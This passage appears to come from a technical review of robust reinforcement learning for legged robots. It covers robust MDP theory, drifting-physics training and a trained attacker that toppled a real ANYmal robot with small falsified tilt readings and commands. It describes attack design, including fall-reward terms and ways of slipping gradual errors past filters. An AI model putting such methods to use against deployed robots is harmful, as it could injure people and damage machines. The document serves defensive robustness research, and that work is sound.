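Schott and colleagues found the same overcaution in a small grid world with a goal in one corner and penalties in some other cells. When the set of possible transitions was rather large, robust value iteration produced an agent that avoided the path to the goal altogether.

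*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains the overcaution by comparing volumes. Many things rarely go badly wrong at once, so the plausible versions of the physics form roughly a ball around the normal one. The smallest rectangular set that contains the ball is a box. A ball fills 52% of its box in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Most of the remaining space lies near the corners, where everything is extreme at once, and an agent trained on the box has to prepare for them.

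The calculation is much harder without a box-shaped set. For non-rectangular sets in general, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem. The 2025 paper shows that the hardness proof does not apply to balls. A ball is a union of infinitely many boxes, each dividing the same total budget differently among the states and actions. The worst-case return within each box is easy to compute, so the task becomes searching over ways to divide the budget.

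*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists this among several recent advances and describes the work as providing a polynomial-time method for balls measured in the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute changes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes, covers both rectangular and non-rectangular models, but only for finitely many states and actions. A walking robot has infinitely many of each, so although this theory explains why its training can produce overcautious policies, it does not yet supply a replacement.

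### One worst case for the whole episode

Tanabe and colleagues assume that the physics is unknown but stays fixed during an episode. Their two examples are robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors and a single arm that ages too slowly to change noticeably within one run.

M2TD3 gives the physical parameters to the critic as an extra input, but not to the policy. The critic can then estimate the return under specific conditions, such as a heavy trunk on a slippery floor. The method keeps five guesses at the worst parameters. Each update improves the policy against the guess with the lowest estimated return, then changes that guess to lower the return further. If two guesses come too close together, or one is hardly ever the worst, the method replaces one with a random guess.

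The experiments also show that training agents for physics that can change at every step can lower their performance when the physics stays fixed. Tanabe and colleagues compared their approach, which trains agents for fixed physics, with M3DDPG, which assumes the worst parameters at each step separately. Both used DDPG as the underlying algorithm, and the agents were tested on fixed parameters. The agents trained for fixed physics had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks, though the difference was tiny on a few of these. On one HalfCheetah task, their worst-case return was 2,540, compared with −580 for M3DDPG's agents.

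Domain randomisation was a stronger competitor, with a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on six of the 19 tasks and usually a higher average return. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is less stable than optimising an average.

### Physics that drifts

Zouitine and colleagues allow the physics to change during an episode, but only gradually. A vector $\psi$ holds the uncertain parameters, such as the pendulum's mass and length, and the attacker may change it by at most $L$ per step:

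$$\lVert\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\rVert\le L$$

They call this a time-constrained robust MDP. GRAD's second limit has the same form, but it restricts perturbations around one normal environment, while $\psi$ can drift across a wide range of physics. If $L$ is a thousandth of the range of the pendulum's rod length, the rod can change by 0.4 millimetres per step. At fifty steps a second, a quarter swing takes about 25 steps, so the rod can change by a centimetre during it. Each pass through the bottom then enlarges the swing by less than 1%.

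The limit complicates planning, because the worst future now depends on the present value of $\psi$. Take two robots with identical positions and speeds, one on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the other on a floor with 0.3. If friction can fall by 0.001 per step, the first robot has 500 steps before its floor could become as slippery as the other's. The two robots therefore have different worst-case returns, and a value function that depends only on $s$ cannot represent both. Zouitine and colleagues solve this by adding $\psi$ to the state and letting the attacker choose the change $b$:

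$$v_{n+1}(s,\psi)=\max_a\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim p_{\psi+b}}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v_n(s',\psi+b)\big]$$

They proved that this update converges. If two value functions differ by at most $d$ anywhere, updating both leaves them at most $\gamma d$ apart, because taking the best action and the worst $b$ cannot widen the gap and the discount factor shrinks it. With $\gamma=0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 459 updates. The attacker again chooses independently at every point, as in a rectangular problem, but each point now includes the current physics, so the pendulum can't change length abruptly.

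The proof applies only if the agent can see $\psi$. Zouitine and colleagues therefore built three kinds of agent:

- Oracle-TC sees the current state and $\psi$.
- Stacked-TC sees the current state, the previous state and the previous action, from which it may be able to estimate $\psi$.
- TC sees only the current state.

Without access to $\psi$, a best memoryless policy may not exist and the update may never settle. For these agents, the paper instead limits how fast the worst-case return can change as the physics drifts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit per step is

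$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r$$

where $L_P$ and $L_r$ are the largest changes per step in the transition probabilities and the reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_P=0.001$, with an unchanging reward, this is 9.9 per step. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound says nothing after 11 steps. It is even weaker in a deterministic simulator. There, any change in mass that alters the next state moves all the probability from one state to another, which counts as $L_P=2$.

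### Tests with slow drift

The experiments used Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid tries to get up from the floor. Each task had three uncertain parameters, such as floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass, and the researchers scaled each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1. They set $L$ to 0.001, so a parameter needs 1,000 steps, a full episode, to cross its range, compared with the ten steps that GRAD's attackers usually needed to cross theirs.

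Zouitine and colleagues applied the limit to both M2TD3 and RARL. As in Tanabe and colleagues' experiments, RARL's adversary chose the parameters, so the tests did not cover the original version, in which the adversary applies forces. For every method, they trained agents with ten random seeds, then trained new rate-limited attackers against those agents.

To combine tasks with very different rewards, they rescaled each return $v$:

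$$\text{score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert}$$

A TD3 agent trained on the normal physics scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it improves on TD3. On Hopper, TD3, M2TD3 and TC-M2TD3 earned returns of 777, 1,120 and 2,511. TC-M2TD3 scores about 5 there because its gain over TD3 was about five times M2TD3's, although its return was only 2.2 times as high as M2TD3's. The table shows average scores over the five tasks. For the last two columns, the researchers held the physics fixed and tested 1,000 combinations of parameters.

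| Training | Rate-limited attack | Worst fixed physics | Average fixed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

TC-M2TD3 clearly outperformed domain randomisation under the rate-limited attack, though the scores overstate the margin. Its actual return was 1% lower on Ant, 53% higher on Hopper and 23% higher on average over the five tasks. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's listed return is below TD3's, so the formula would give M2TD3 a score of −1, but the paper reports 1. Leaving that task out doesn't change the ranking, with TC-M2TD3 at 2.6 and domain randomisation at 1.6.

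A bigger concern is that the attack was mild, with scores close to those for average fixed physics. On Ant, TC-M2TD3 earned 7,181 under attack, 7,367 on average over the fixed settings, and −271 in the worst of them. A rate-limited attacker can leave $\psi$ unchanged, so one that started from the worst setting would do about as much damage as that setting does. These attackers either started from ordinary physics, with too little time to reach the worst setting, or were poorly trained. Zouitine and colleagues checked that the attackers' training had levelled off, which shows that they had stopped improving but not that they had learned to attack well.

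The score of 2.9 therefore mainly reflects good performance across a range of physics settings that drift slightly. Under the worst fixed physics, TC-M2TD3 and M2TD3 had indistinguishable average scores of 1.02 and 1.0 (standard deviations 0.68 and 1.01). On Ant, M2TD3 did much better, earning 2,323 in the worst case, while TC-M2TD3 earned −271. These results give no reason to prefer training against slow drift when the threat is a fixed change, such as a harmful load strapped to a robot before it sets off.

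Zouitine and colleagues attribute the weakness of older methods to rectangularity. That explanation fits RARL, whose adversary can change the parameters completely at every step, but not M2TD3, which assumes that they never change during an episode. M2TD3's weakness more likely comes from the width of the parameter ranges. Ant's two front legs normally have masses of 0.04 and 0.06, but the range for each extends to 3.0, at least 50 times as much. An agent that trains mainly against the worst corner of such a range gets little practice with a normal body. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) makes the general point that worst-case training depends on someone choosing a realistic range.

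### Estimating the physics from recent movement

An agent that knows its floor has become slippery can shorten its steps, and it doesn't have to walk cautiously on every other floor. The three versions of TC-M2TD3 give some idea of how much this knowledge is worth. The table shows returns under the rate-limited attack:

| Task | Current state only | With previous transition | With true parameters |
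|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,181 | 6,502 | 7,268 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,516 | 6,377 | 7,507 |
| Hopper | 2,511 | 3,047 | 3,386 |
| Walker | 4,964 | 5,724 | 5,344 |
| HumanoidStandup | 129,183 | 85,524 | 114,411 |

Giving the agent the true parameters raised the return by 35% on Hopper and 15% on HalfCheetah, but made almost no difference on Ant. Giving it the previous transition helped on Hopper and Walker but severely hurt performance on HumanoidStandup. In principle, an agent can ignore an input it doesn't need, so the losses probably occur because training is harder with more inputs.

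A single transition also contains too little information. Suppose a robot pushes a crate of unknown mass $m$ across a floor with an unknown friction coefficient $\mu$. While the crate slides, its acceleration under a force $F$ is

$$a=\frac Fm-\mu g$$

Pushing the crate once gives the robot one equation with two unknowns, mass and friction. If a push of 20 newtons produces an acceleration of 2.04 metres per second squared and a push of 30 newtons produces 4.04, the robot can calculate that the mass is 5 kilograms and the friction coefficient is 0.2. If the crate doesn't move, the push shows only that friction is at least strong enough to hold it. Similarly, until one of its feet slips, the robot can't distinguish a floor with a coefficient of 0.8 from one with 0.4.

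Slow drift makes a longer history useful. With $L=0.001$, a parameter can move by at most 5% of its range in 50 steps, so an agent could average out sensor noise over a full second of movement. If the physics could change completely at every step, past movements would reveal nothing about the next one. Zouitine and colleagues tested only one previous transition, so a longer memory might well do better. Pinto and colleagues mention two earlier approaches of this kind, recurrent networks and a separate module that identifies the parameters during operation. However, Tanabe and colleagues cite reports that a recurrent version of SAC sometimes had a lower worst-case return than agents with no robust training.

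Recent theory supports adaptation in the long run. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* shows that certain learning algorithms can be converted into policies with the best possible worst-case average reward, even when the uncertainty is not rectangular. The algorithms must have sublinear regret, which means that their average shortfall per step, compared with an agent that knew the physics from the start, shrinks towards zero. But a long-run average does not reflect early mistakes, and a robot may fall while it is still learning that the floor is slippery. It needs to start with a cautious gait, which it can relax as it gathers evidence.

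Adaptation also relies on accurate sensors. An attacker who falsifies the readings could make the robot overestimate its load and push too hard. A robot that estimates its own physics should therefore limit how far the estimate can change its behaviour.

### What could change mass or friction

Most changes in mass happen without an attacker. Tanabe and colleagues mention part replacements, and Zouitine and colleagues give the example of a rod that stretches or loses mass through wear. Snow can also build up on a robot's back, and a sprayer gets lighter as its tank empties. The drift in the tests was faster, with HalfCheetah's torso able to gain or lose 6.9 grams per step, or about 140 grams a second. Wear takes months or years, so fixed physics is the better model for a single run.

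An attacker can add a load or spill oil on the floor without access to the robot's electronics. A limit on drift excludes such changes because they are sudden. The oil stays in one place, but the friction under the robot's foot drops in a single step when the foot reaches the spill. However, the attacker can't switch the floor back and forth to suit the robot's stride, so a rectangular model allows far more than the attacker can do. A non-rectangular model in Grand-Clément's notes, nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice", comes closer by limiting how many states can deviate from normal.

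A simple approximation for training would be to let the physics drift slowly and allow the attacker one or two sudden changes per episode. The attacker should also choose the starting physics, since adding a load to the robot before it sets off is among the easiest attacks to carry out.

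## A rate-limited attack on a real four-legged robot

The rate-limited attackers used to test GRAD and the drifting physics of Zouitine and colleagues existed only in simulation. In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained a rate-limited attacker and ran part of the attack on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, whose walking controller had an unusually good record outdoors. They limited both the size of the attack and how much it could change per step, basing those limits on experience with robots in the field.

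### The controller under attack

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained this controller in two stages, described in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. A "teacher" policy learned to walk in simulation with exact data on the terrain, the floor's friction and any outside forces. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot can sense. The student has a recurrent memory and makes 50 decisions a second.

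It walked a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in 78 minutes without falling. Four ANYmals also used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by the US defence research agency, and covered more than 1,700 metres without falling. Their team won the final on 23 September 2021, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

The training included random forces on the body, slippery feet and badly distorted terrain maps. However, the noise that Miki and colleagues describe for the student affects only the terrain heights. In their formula, the student receives the robot's body readings unchanged, including the orientation, which Shi and colleagues attacked.

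### Limits taken from the field

A walking robot can't measure its tilt directly. A program called a state estimator calculates it from noisy motion sensors and a model of the robot, both of which introduce errors. Shi and colleagues compared the estimate with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They therefore let the attacker alter the estimated tilt by up to 3 degrees. They didn't let it alter the joint angles because modern joint sensors are nearly free of error.

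The attacker could also change the speed commands, which normally come from an operator or a navigation program, and apply forces to the feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. Each quantity could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step of 0.02 seconds:

| What the attacker changes | Largest value | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards or sideways | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
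| Commanded turning speed | 0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Estimated roll, pitch and yaw | 3° | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

The reversal time in every row is 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, which is twice as many steps as GRAD's attackers usually needed. The forces are small, since 15 newtons is about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot.

False commands and false orientations are both observation attacks, and the foot forces are a dynamics attack.

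### A smooth attacker, rewarded for falls

The attacker is a neural network that receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs new perturbations 50 times a second. Shi and colleagues trained it with PPO. Like SA-RL, it needs a working copy of the victim but not its gradients. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-\mathbb 1_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta^i\rVert_\infty$$

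The attacker loses a point for every step on which the robot has not yet failed. The auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}$ rewards partial progress, with terms for tilting the body, shaking it and pushing the motors past their torque limits.

The last term is the smoothness penalty. In it, $\theta^i$ holds the weights of the attacker's layer $i$, and the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For the type of network used, the product of these norms is an upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change. If three layers have norms of 2, 1.5 and 1, the product is 3, so changing each input by at most 0.01 changes each output by at most 0.03.

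Without the penalty, trained attackers tended to jump back and forth between the extremes, while the measured estimation error rarely changed sign. A rate limit alone would still let an attacker sweep from one extreme to the other every 0.4 seconds. The penalty discourages large changes in the perturbation while the robot's state changes little, but it is a soft limit, and its effect depends on $\lambda$.

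Most attackers in this field are trained on the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the robot did not fall. A walking robot's reward includes penalties for missing the commanded speed and for using too much torque, and a fall ends the episode, which stops the penalties. Suppose a robot that walks badly receives −0.2 per step. Its total is −200 over 1,000 steps, but −20 if it falls after 100. An attacker trained to minimize the return would therefore keep this robot walking badly rather than make it fall.

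Removing the penalty for each step survived also left the attacker unable to cause falls. Without the tilt and shake terms, or without the torque term, the attacker still succeeded but needed 650 and 720 training iterations respectively, up from 240.

Each training run tends to produce an attacker that makes the robot fail in one way. Shi and colleagues changed the weights of the reward terms and found other failures, including an overloaded knee motor and a collision between the body and a front leg. Testing for several kinds of damage therefore requires several attackers.

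### Two channels together

Shi and colleagues trained a separate attacker for every combination of three channels (commands, orientation and foot forces). Attackers limited to one channel could not make the robot fall, but every attacker with two or three channels could. GRAD's mixed attacks also combined two targets, but only in simulated tasks much simpler than this controller's.

The published results list only success or failure for each combination, not success rates. The three failures show only that training found no successful attack, and a better search might find one. Even so, it is striking that attackers with more channels did better, since they had a larger space to search.

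A likely explanation is that one channel can put the robot in a position where a small error in another matters. In a simulated test on stairs, the attacker first turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall. On flat ground, the attacker skipped the turn. A false tilt of 3 degrees does little to a robot walking steadily, but it may be enough to make it fall while it is turning at the edge of a step.

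Testing each sensor and each input separately, as an engineer might reasonably do, would have passed this controller on all three counts.

### What happened on the real robot

The hardware test used false orientations and false commands on flat ground. Shi and colleagues left out the foot forces because they could not reproduce them accurately outside the simulator. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the real robot lost its balance much as the simulated one had. The team stopped the test before the robot hit the ground, to avoid damaging it. With the errors scaled down to 2 degrees, both the real and the simulated robot kept walking.

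The agreement between simulation and hardware is the most valuable result here because it suggests that a weakness found in the simulator comes from the controller and not from the simulated physics. The paper does not report how many hardware trials the team ran, so readers can't judge how reliably the attack works.

The threshold between 2 and 3 degrees is uncertain, and the safe limit for this controller could be lower than 2 degrees. Shi and colleagues describe the smaller attack as rescaled, and an attacker trained specifically for a 2-degree limit might have found a different sequence that works.

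The robot's ordinary estimation error also reaches nearly 3 degrees, but the orientation attack failed on its own, even in simulation. For ordinary error to topple the robot, it would have to follow a harmful sequence while the operator happened to send the wrong commands. Shi and colleagues still call the risk of such failures in normal operation "non-negligible", and they add that the error tends to grow on uneven or slippery ground.

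The controller's record also suggests that this is rare. It made about 234,000 decisions without a fall on the mountain trail, where the estimation error was probably larger than indoors. Still, the trail and the competition together cover only about 3.9 kilometres, which is less evidence than a company with a hundred robots would want. If falls occur independently at a constant rate, covering that distance without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one fall per 1.3 kilometres.

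### What ordinary tests miss

To compare the attacker with standard tests, Shi and colleagues used a simpler ANYmal controller that has no memory and no view of the terrain. The simulated robot walked forwards at 0.4 metres per second while a force of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body. They tried four kinds of push:

- a constant force in a random direction
- a random force that changed every two seconds
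- the maximum force in a random direction, again changing every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The trained attacker, with the same force limits, made the robot fall every time.

The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, which is good evidence that random pushes of this kind are harmless. The true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But these trials didn't test pushes that respond to the robot. The standard tests apply pushes regardless of which foot is on the ground, whereas the attacker sees the joints and can adjust the force at every step. A push is probably most effective when the robot is least able to recover from it.

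Shi and colleagues trained a similar policy with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without random forces, but a trained attacker limited to 100 newtons still made the robot fall.

The team also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simpler controller by joystick. The volunteers could push the simulated robot and override its sideways and turning commands, and each had five minutes to attack after learning the controls. Only three made the robot fall, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. For a fairer comparison, the team trained an attacker that received no joint data and could change its output only five times a second. It made the robot fall in 1.38 seconds, and the robot rolled over at 5.04 radians per second, compared with 2.80 in the most violent fall a volunteer caused.

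Five minutes is a short time to learn such a task, and the trained attacker had far more practice in simulation, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient human could do. But it does show that pushing a robot around for a few minutes, as many teams do to check their controllers, is likely to miss weaknesses of this kind.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues also made a simulated Unitree A1 robot fall when it used model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans the next movements from equations of motion. The attacker had the same limits on commands and orientation as before.

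### Attack, repair and renewed attack

To repair the ANYmal controller, Shi and colleagues continued its training with about 5% of the simulated robots facing the trained attacker at any time instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the share low because an attacker that nearly always succeeds can make a policy too cautious.

They then trained new attackers against the repaired controller, with orientation limits from 0.1 to 5 degrees. None succeeded in simulation or on the real robot, even when an operator also pushed the robot by hand. In separate tests on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance under perturbation, while the repaired one recovered.

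The repair cost little in normal walking. The table shows how the averages changed:

| Terrain | Error in following the commanded speed | Joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +2 mm/s | +0.42 Nm |
| Stairs | +8 mm/s | +0.26 Nm |
| Random stones | +6 mm/s | −0.26 Nm |
| Rough | −6 mm/s | −1.76 Nm |

An experiment with the simpler controller shows why the procedure needs a new attack after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained the controller with random forces that were mostly forwards or backwards, so it had no practice with sideways pushes. The first attacker learned to push the robot to the left. After fine-tuning against that attacker, the robot resisted pushes to the left but was still vulnerable to pushes to the right, a weakness that testing with only the first attacker would have missed. A second attacker soon learned to exploit it, and another round of fine-tuning improved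 the robot's resistance on both sides.

They also used attackers to score each policy's robustness in newtons. During training, they varied the attacker's force limit and gave it the limit as an input, so that it learned to attack at many strengths. They then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. The policy fine-tuned against attackers withstood the largest forces, followed by the one trained with random forces. This is a better way to find a threshold than scaling down an attack designed for a larger limit, because the attacker can change its strategy as its strength falls.

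The 5-degree result proves less if the new attackers were weak. Andam and colleagues found that attacker settings that exposed one defence often failed against another, so a repaired controller may need an attacker with different settings from the one used on the original. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. They also didn't attack the 208 terrain heights that the controller receives, because they expected reinforcement learning to struggle with so many outputs.

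The paper also doesn't compare its repair with a simpler one. If the controller's original training included no orientation errors, extra training with random errors of a few degrees might have removed part of the weakness. It probably wouldn't have removed all of it, given how random forces fared against a trained attacker, but it would have been easy to test.

### How the false values reached the controller

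The paper does not describe how the false orientations and commands entered the real robot. The researchers ran the robot's software themselves, so they most likely added the errors there, just before the policy received its inputs. Nothing suggests that they physically disturbed the motion sensors or broke into the robot from outside. The hardware test shows how the robot responds to false values, but not whether an outsider could deliver them.

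An outsider would need a copy of the controller to train against, the robot's observations as they arrive, and the ability to change both its orientation estimate and its commands 50 times a second. The commands are probably easier to change, since they often travel over a wireless link.

Some commercial robots have had flaws that would provide such access. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) lists several, including an exploit that could spread between robots over Bluetooth and login credentials shared across a fleet of Unitree machines. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another on the Unitree Go2, an unauthenticated programming interface that let an attacker on the same local network install code. These flaws don't show that ANYmal is open to the same attack, and security differs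 a good deal between makers. Boston Dynamics, for example, gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic key.

An intruder who controls a robot's software can make it fall in simpler ways, such as sending commands straight to the motors. A 3-degree attack is attractive only if the robot checks for cruder interference or the intruder wants the fall to look like an accident. For most designers, the attack is mainly useful for finding ways the robot could fall before an accident happens.

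Direct evidence on legged robots is scarce. Of the roughly 130 sources in Sabouri's survey, only 15 are peer-reviewed and validated on four-legged robots. According to the survey, these robots can tolerate corrupted sensors for less than 50 milliseconds before they become unstable. That figure is plausible only for errors much larger or faster than those in this attack, which could build up less than 1 degree of false tilt in that time.

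### Filters that a slow drift can pass

One safeguard is to reject implausible readings. Benaharon and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk three metres. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs, produced attacks and defences over eight rounds, and each side saw the other's previous programs. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had access to the messages passing between the robot's programs.

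An early defence rejected any tilt reading above 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees. The attacker raised the false tilt gradually, and the early values passed the filter but still made the robot fall. The defender lowered the limit to 0.22 radians, or about 13 degrees, and the robot then completed two of three walks. In later rounds, another attacker added a constant error to the measured turning rates that was too small for the filter to reject, and the defender had to tighten that check too.

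The defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks strong enough to stop an undefended robot. The experiment was a single series of eight rounds on one simple task, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern, in which attackers moved just below each new threshold.

A threshold on tilt could not have stopped the ANYmal attack, because even the tighter limit is more than four times the 3 degrees that Shi and colleagues used. That limit would also reject correct readings on steep ground, since the mountain trail's 38% slopes tilt a robot by about 21 degrees if its body stays parallel to the ground. A useful check would have to compare the tilt estimate with other evidence and still tolerate the estimator's ordinary error of nearly 3 degrees.

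### Later work on legged robots

The most direct successor is the 2025 humanoid study by Zhang and colleagues, which reuses the smoothness penalty and also rewards the attacker when the robot falls. Their attacker interfered more often during dancing than during simple walking. The real G1 robot lost its balance 26 seconds into a 48-second dance when it ran the policy trained with domain randomisation, but it finished the dance with the adversarially trained policy. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the real robot in this test or in their terrain tests.

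Other studies attack four-legged robots only in simulation. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), falsified states made an ANYmal collapse within 1.5 seconds and an Aliengo lose its balance within about two seconds. The perturbations rose and fell periodically, possibly in time with the robot's steps. This fits the idea that timing gives trained attackers much of their advantage over random pushes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses an ANYmal and compares a trained attacker with several variants of FGSM and PGD.

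As a defense, *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* trains a walking policy against a second network that applies forces based on the robot's state. To keep training stable, the method bounds the robot's cost relative to the strength of the force, so stronger pushes are allowed to cause larger errors. The team deployed the resulting policies on real four-legged robots.

Researchers still use standard push tests. *HAFO* (2025), which trains a humanoid to withstand strong forces, measures robustness with constant and one-second pushes from eight directions, increasing the force until the robot loses its balance. Such tests are a fair measure of the largest steady push a robot can take, and they're easy to repeat in another laboratory. They are similar to the tests that found no failures in the simpler ANYmal controller.

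No later study appears to have repeated the attack on a real legged robot. A replication would be most useful if it reported the number of trials and trained a separate attacker for each orientation limit, which would show whether the threshold lies between 2 and 3 degrees.

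## The attacks compared, and the defence each one calls for

PGD and the attack on ANYmal both falsify a policy's inputs, but PGD can reverse its perturbation in one step, while the ANYmal attack needs twenty. Averaging the last few readings would weaken PGD but hardly affect the ANYmal attack. The table compares the seven kinds of attack on reversal time and other points. The papers do not give the reversal times, which follow from the published limits.

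| Attack | Target | Freedom over time, with calculated reversal time | Access needed | Strongest demonstration | First defence to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks such as PGD | observation | free at each step; 1 step | network gradients, write access to sensor data | hardware: small wheeled robot, not trained by reinforcement learning | smoothness regularisation |
| Trained attackers (SA-RL, PA-AD) | observation | free at each step; 1 step | simulator, copy of the policy, write access to sensor data | simulation | alternating training with memory and regularisation |
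| Printed or projected patterns | observation, through the scene | print fixed in the scene, so undefined; projector 1 step in principle | a place in the camera's view, usually a network to optimise against | hardware: test flights of commercial drones | a different kind of sensor that can stop the robot by itself |
| Torque injection | action | fixed for the episode, so no reversal; other versions 1 step | simulator, copy of the policy, write access to motor commands | simulation | spare torque, torque limits and signed commands |
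| Rate-limited attackers used to test GRAD | observation, action or both | limited change; usually 10 steps | simulator, copy of the policy, write access to data | simulation | training against a growing population of attackers |
| Altered physics | dynamics | slow drift, 1,000 steps; RARL's forces 1 step | physical contact, such as adding a load | simulation | domain randomisation over measured ranges |
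| Attack on ANYmal | observation; also dynamics in simulation | limited change; 20 steps | copy of the controller, live observations, write access to tilt and commands | hardware, number of trials unreported | fine-tuning against a trained attacker, then new attackers |

Reversal times counted in steps can mislead because steps differ in length. The ANYmal attack takes twice as many steps as the GRAD attack on HalfCheetah but slightly less time, at 0.4 seconds compared with 0.5.

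The most plausible attacks for an outsider are patterns added to the scene and physical changes such as loads and spills, because only these work without access to the robot's software or wiring. None of the demonstrations took place on a machine in ordinary operation.

### What each target leaves for the defender

A false observation takes information away from the policy. After an altered torque or a shove, the next reading still shows where the robot is, so the robot can correct the error.

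A wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor shows how much this matters. Let $x$ be its distance from the line in millimetres. At each step, the robot corrects a fraction $k$ of the distance it measures. One attacker adds an error $b$ to the measurement, and another adds an error $d$ to the movement:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t+b)+d$$

If both errors are constant, the robot settles at

$$x=\frac dk-b$$

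The next table shows how far the robot ends up from the line under three disturbances, with gentle and strong corrections. Under the alternating error, the robot swings from side to side by the distance shown.

| Disturbance | $k=0.1$ | $k=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Movement error of 1 mm per step | 10 mm | 2 mm |
| Constant false reading of 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| False reading alternating between +20 and −20 mm | 1 mm | 7 mm |

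A stronger correction (a higher $k$) reduces the effect of movement errors but increases the effect of rapid false readings. It doesn't change the effect of a constant false reading, because the robot still steers to where the sensor reads zero, which is 20 millimetres from the line. A neural network is more complicated than this rule, but smoothness regularisation affects it much as lowering $k$ would.

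Feedback also needs spare motor capacity and enough time. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a four-legged Go1 robot could recover from pushes, and the robot's policies succeeded 50.3% of the time. Policies retrained with pushes twice as strong succeeded 17.8% of the time, and those retrained with more frequent pushes succeeded 10.3% of the time. Retraining under the harder conditions did not restore the original success rate, possibly because the robot had too little time to recover between pushes, or because 25 million training steps were too few for the harder tasks.

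To defend against a false reading, an agent needs information from memory or from another sensor. If the line-follower's reading jumps 20 millimetres in one step, but its wheels can move it only 5, it can reject the new reading by comparing it with the last one. If the false distance grows by a tenth of a millimetre per step, each reading is plausible given the last, so the robot needs another sensor.

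### Fast errors, slow errors and delay

Filtering works on errors that change faster than the robot does. The table shows the peak percentage of a false reading that remains after a moving average, for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. In the middle case, the error moves from one extreme to the other in 20 steps and then straight back, as the ANYmal attacker's limits would allow.

| Readings averaged | Alternating every step | Reversing over 20 steps | Constant | Added delay |
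|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 93% | 100% | 20 ms |
| 10 | 0% | 75% | 100% | 90 ms |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 390 ms |

An attacker could beat even the longest average by moving slowly to one extreme and staying there.

*RoAd-RL* covers 192 combinations of attack and defence on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated highway. Averaging the last three observations did consistently well, and some other common defences lowered performance more than the attacks they were meant to stop. But none of the attacks was a slow drift.

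The delay from filtering can be as harmful as the attack. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that delaying Hopper's actions by one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) cut the scores of agents trained with two of the strongest robust methods by about two-thirds. A filtered reading differs slightly from a late action, but both make the robot respond to a state that has passed. A walking robot may tolerate averaging over three readings but fall over with ten, while a slow wheeled robot might manage with either.

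A slow error calls for estimation instead. The robot compares its usual reading with an independent one, treats the difference as bias and subtracts it. Between two independent readings $N$ steps apart, an attacker limited to a change of $\delta$ per step can add at most $N\delta$ of new error, so a robot that can tolerate an error of $e$ needs an independent reading at least every $e/\delta$ steps. With the ANYmal attacker's limit of 0.3 degrees per step, and 2 degrees as a rough guess at the tolerable error, the robot would need an independent tilt reading every six steps, or about eight times a second. If the attacker could change the error by any amount in one step, the robot would need an independent reading at every step.

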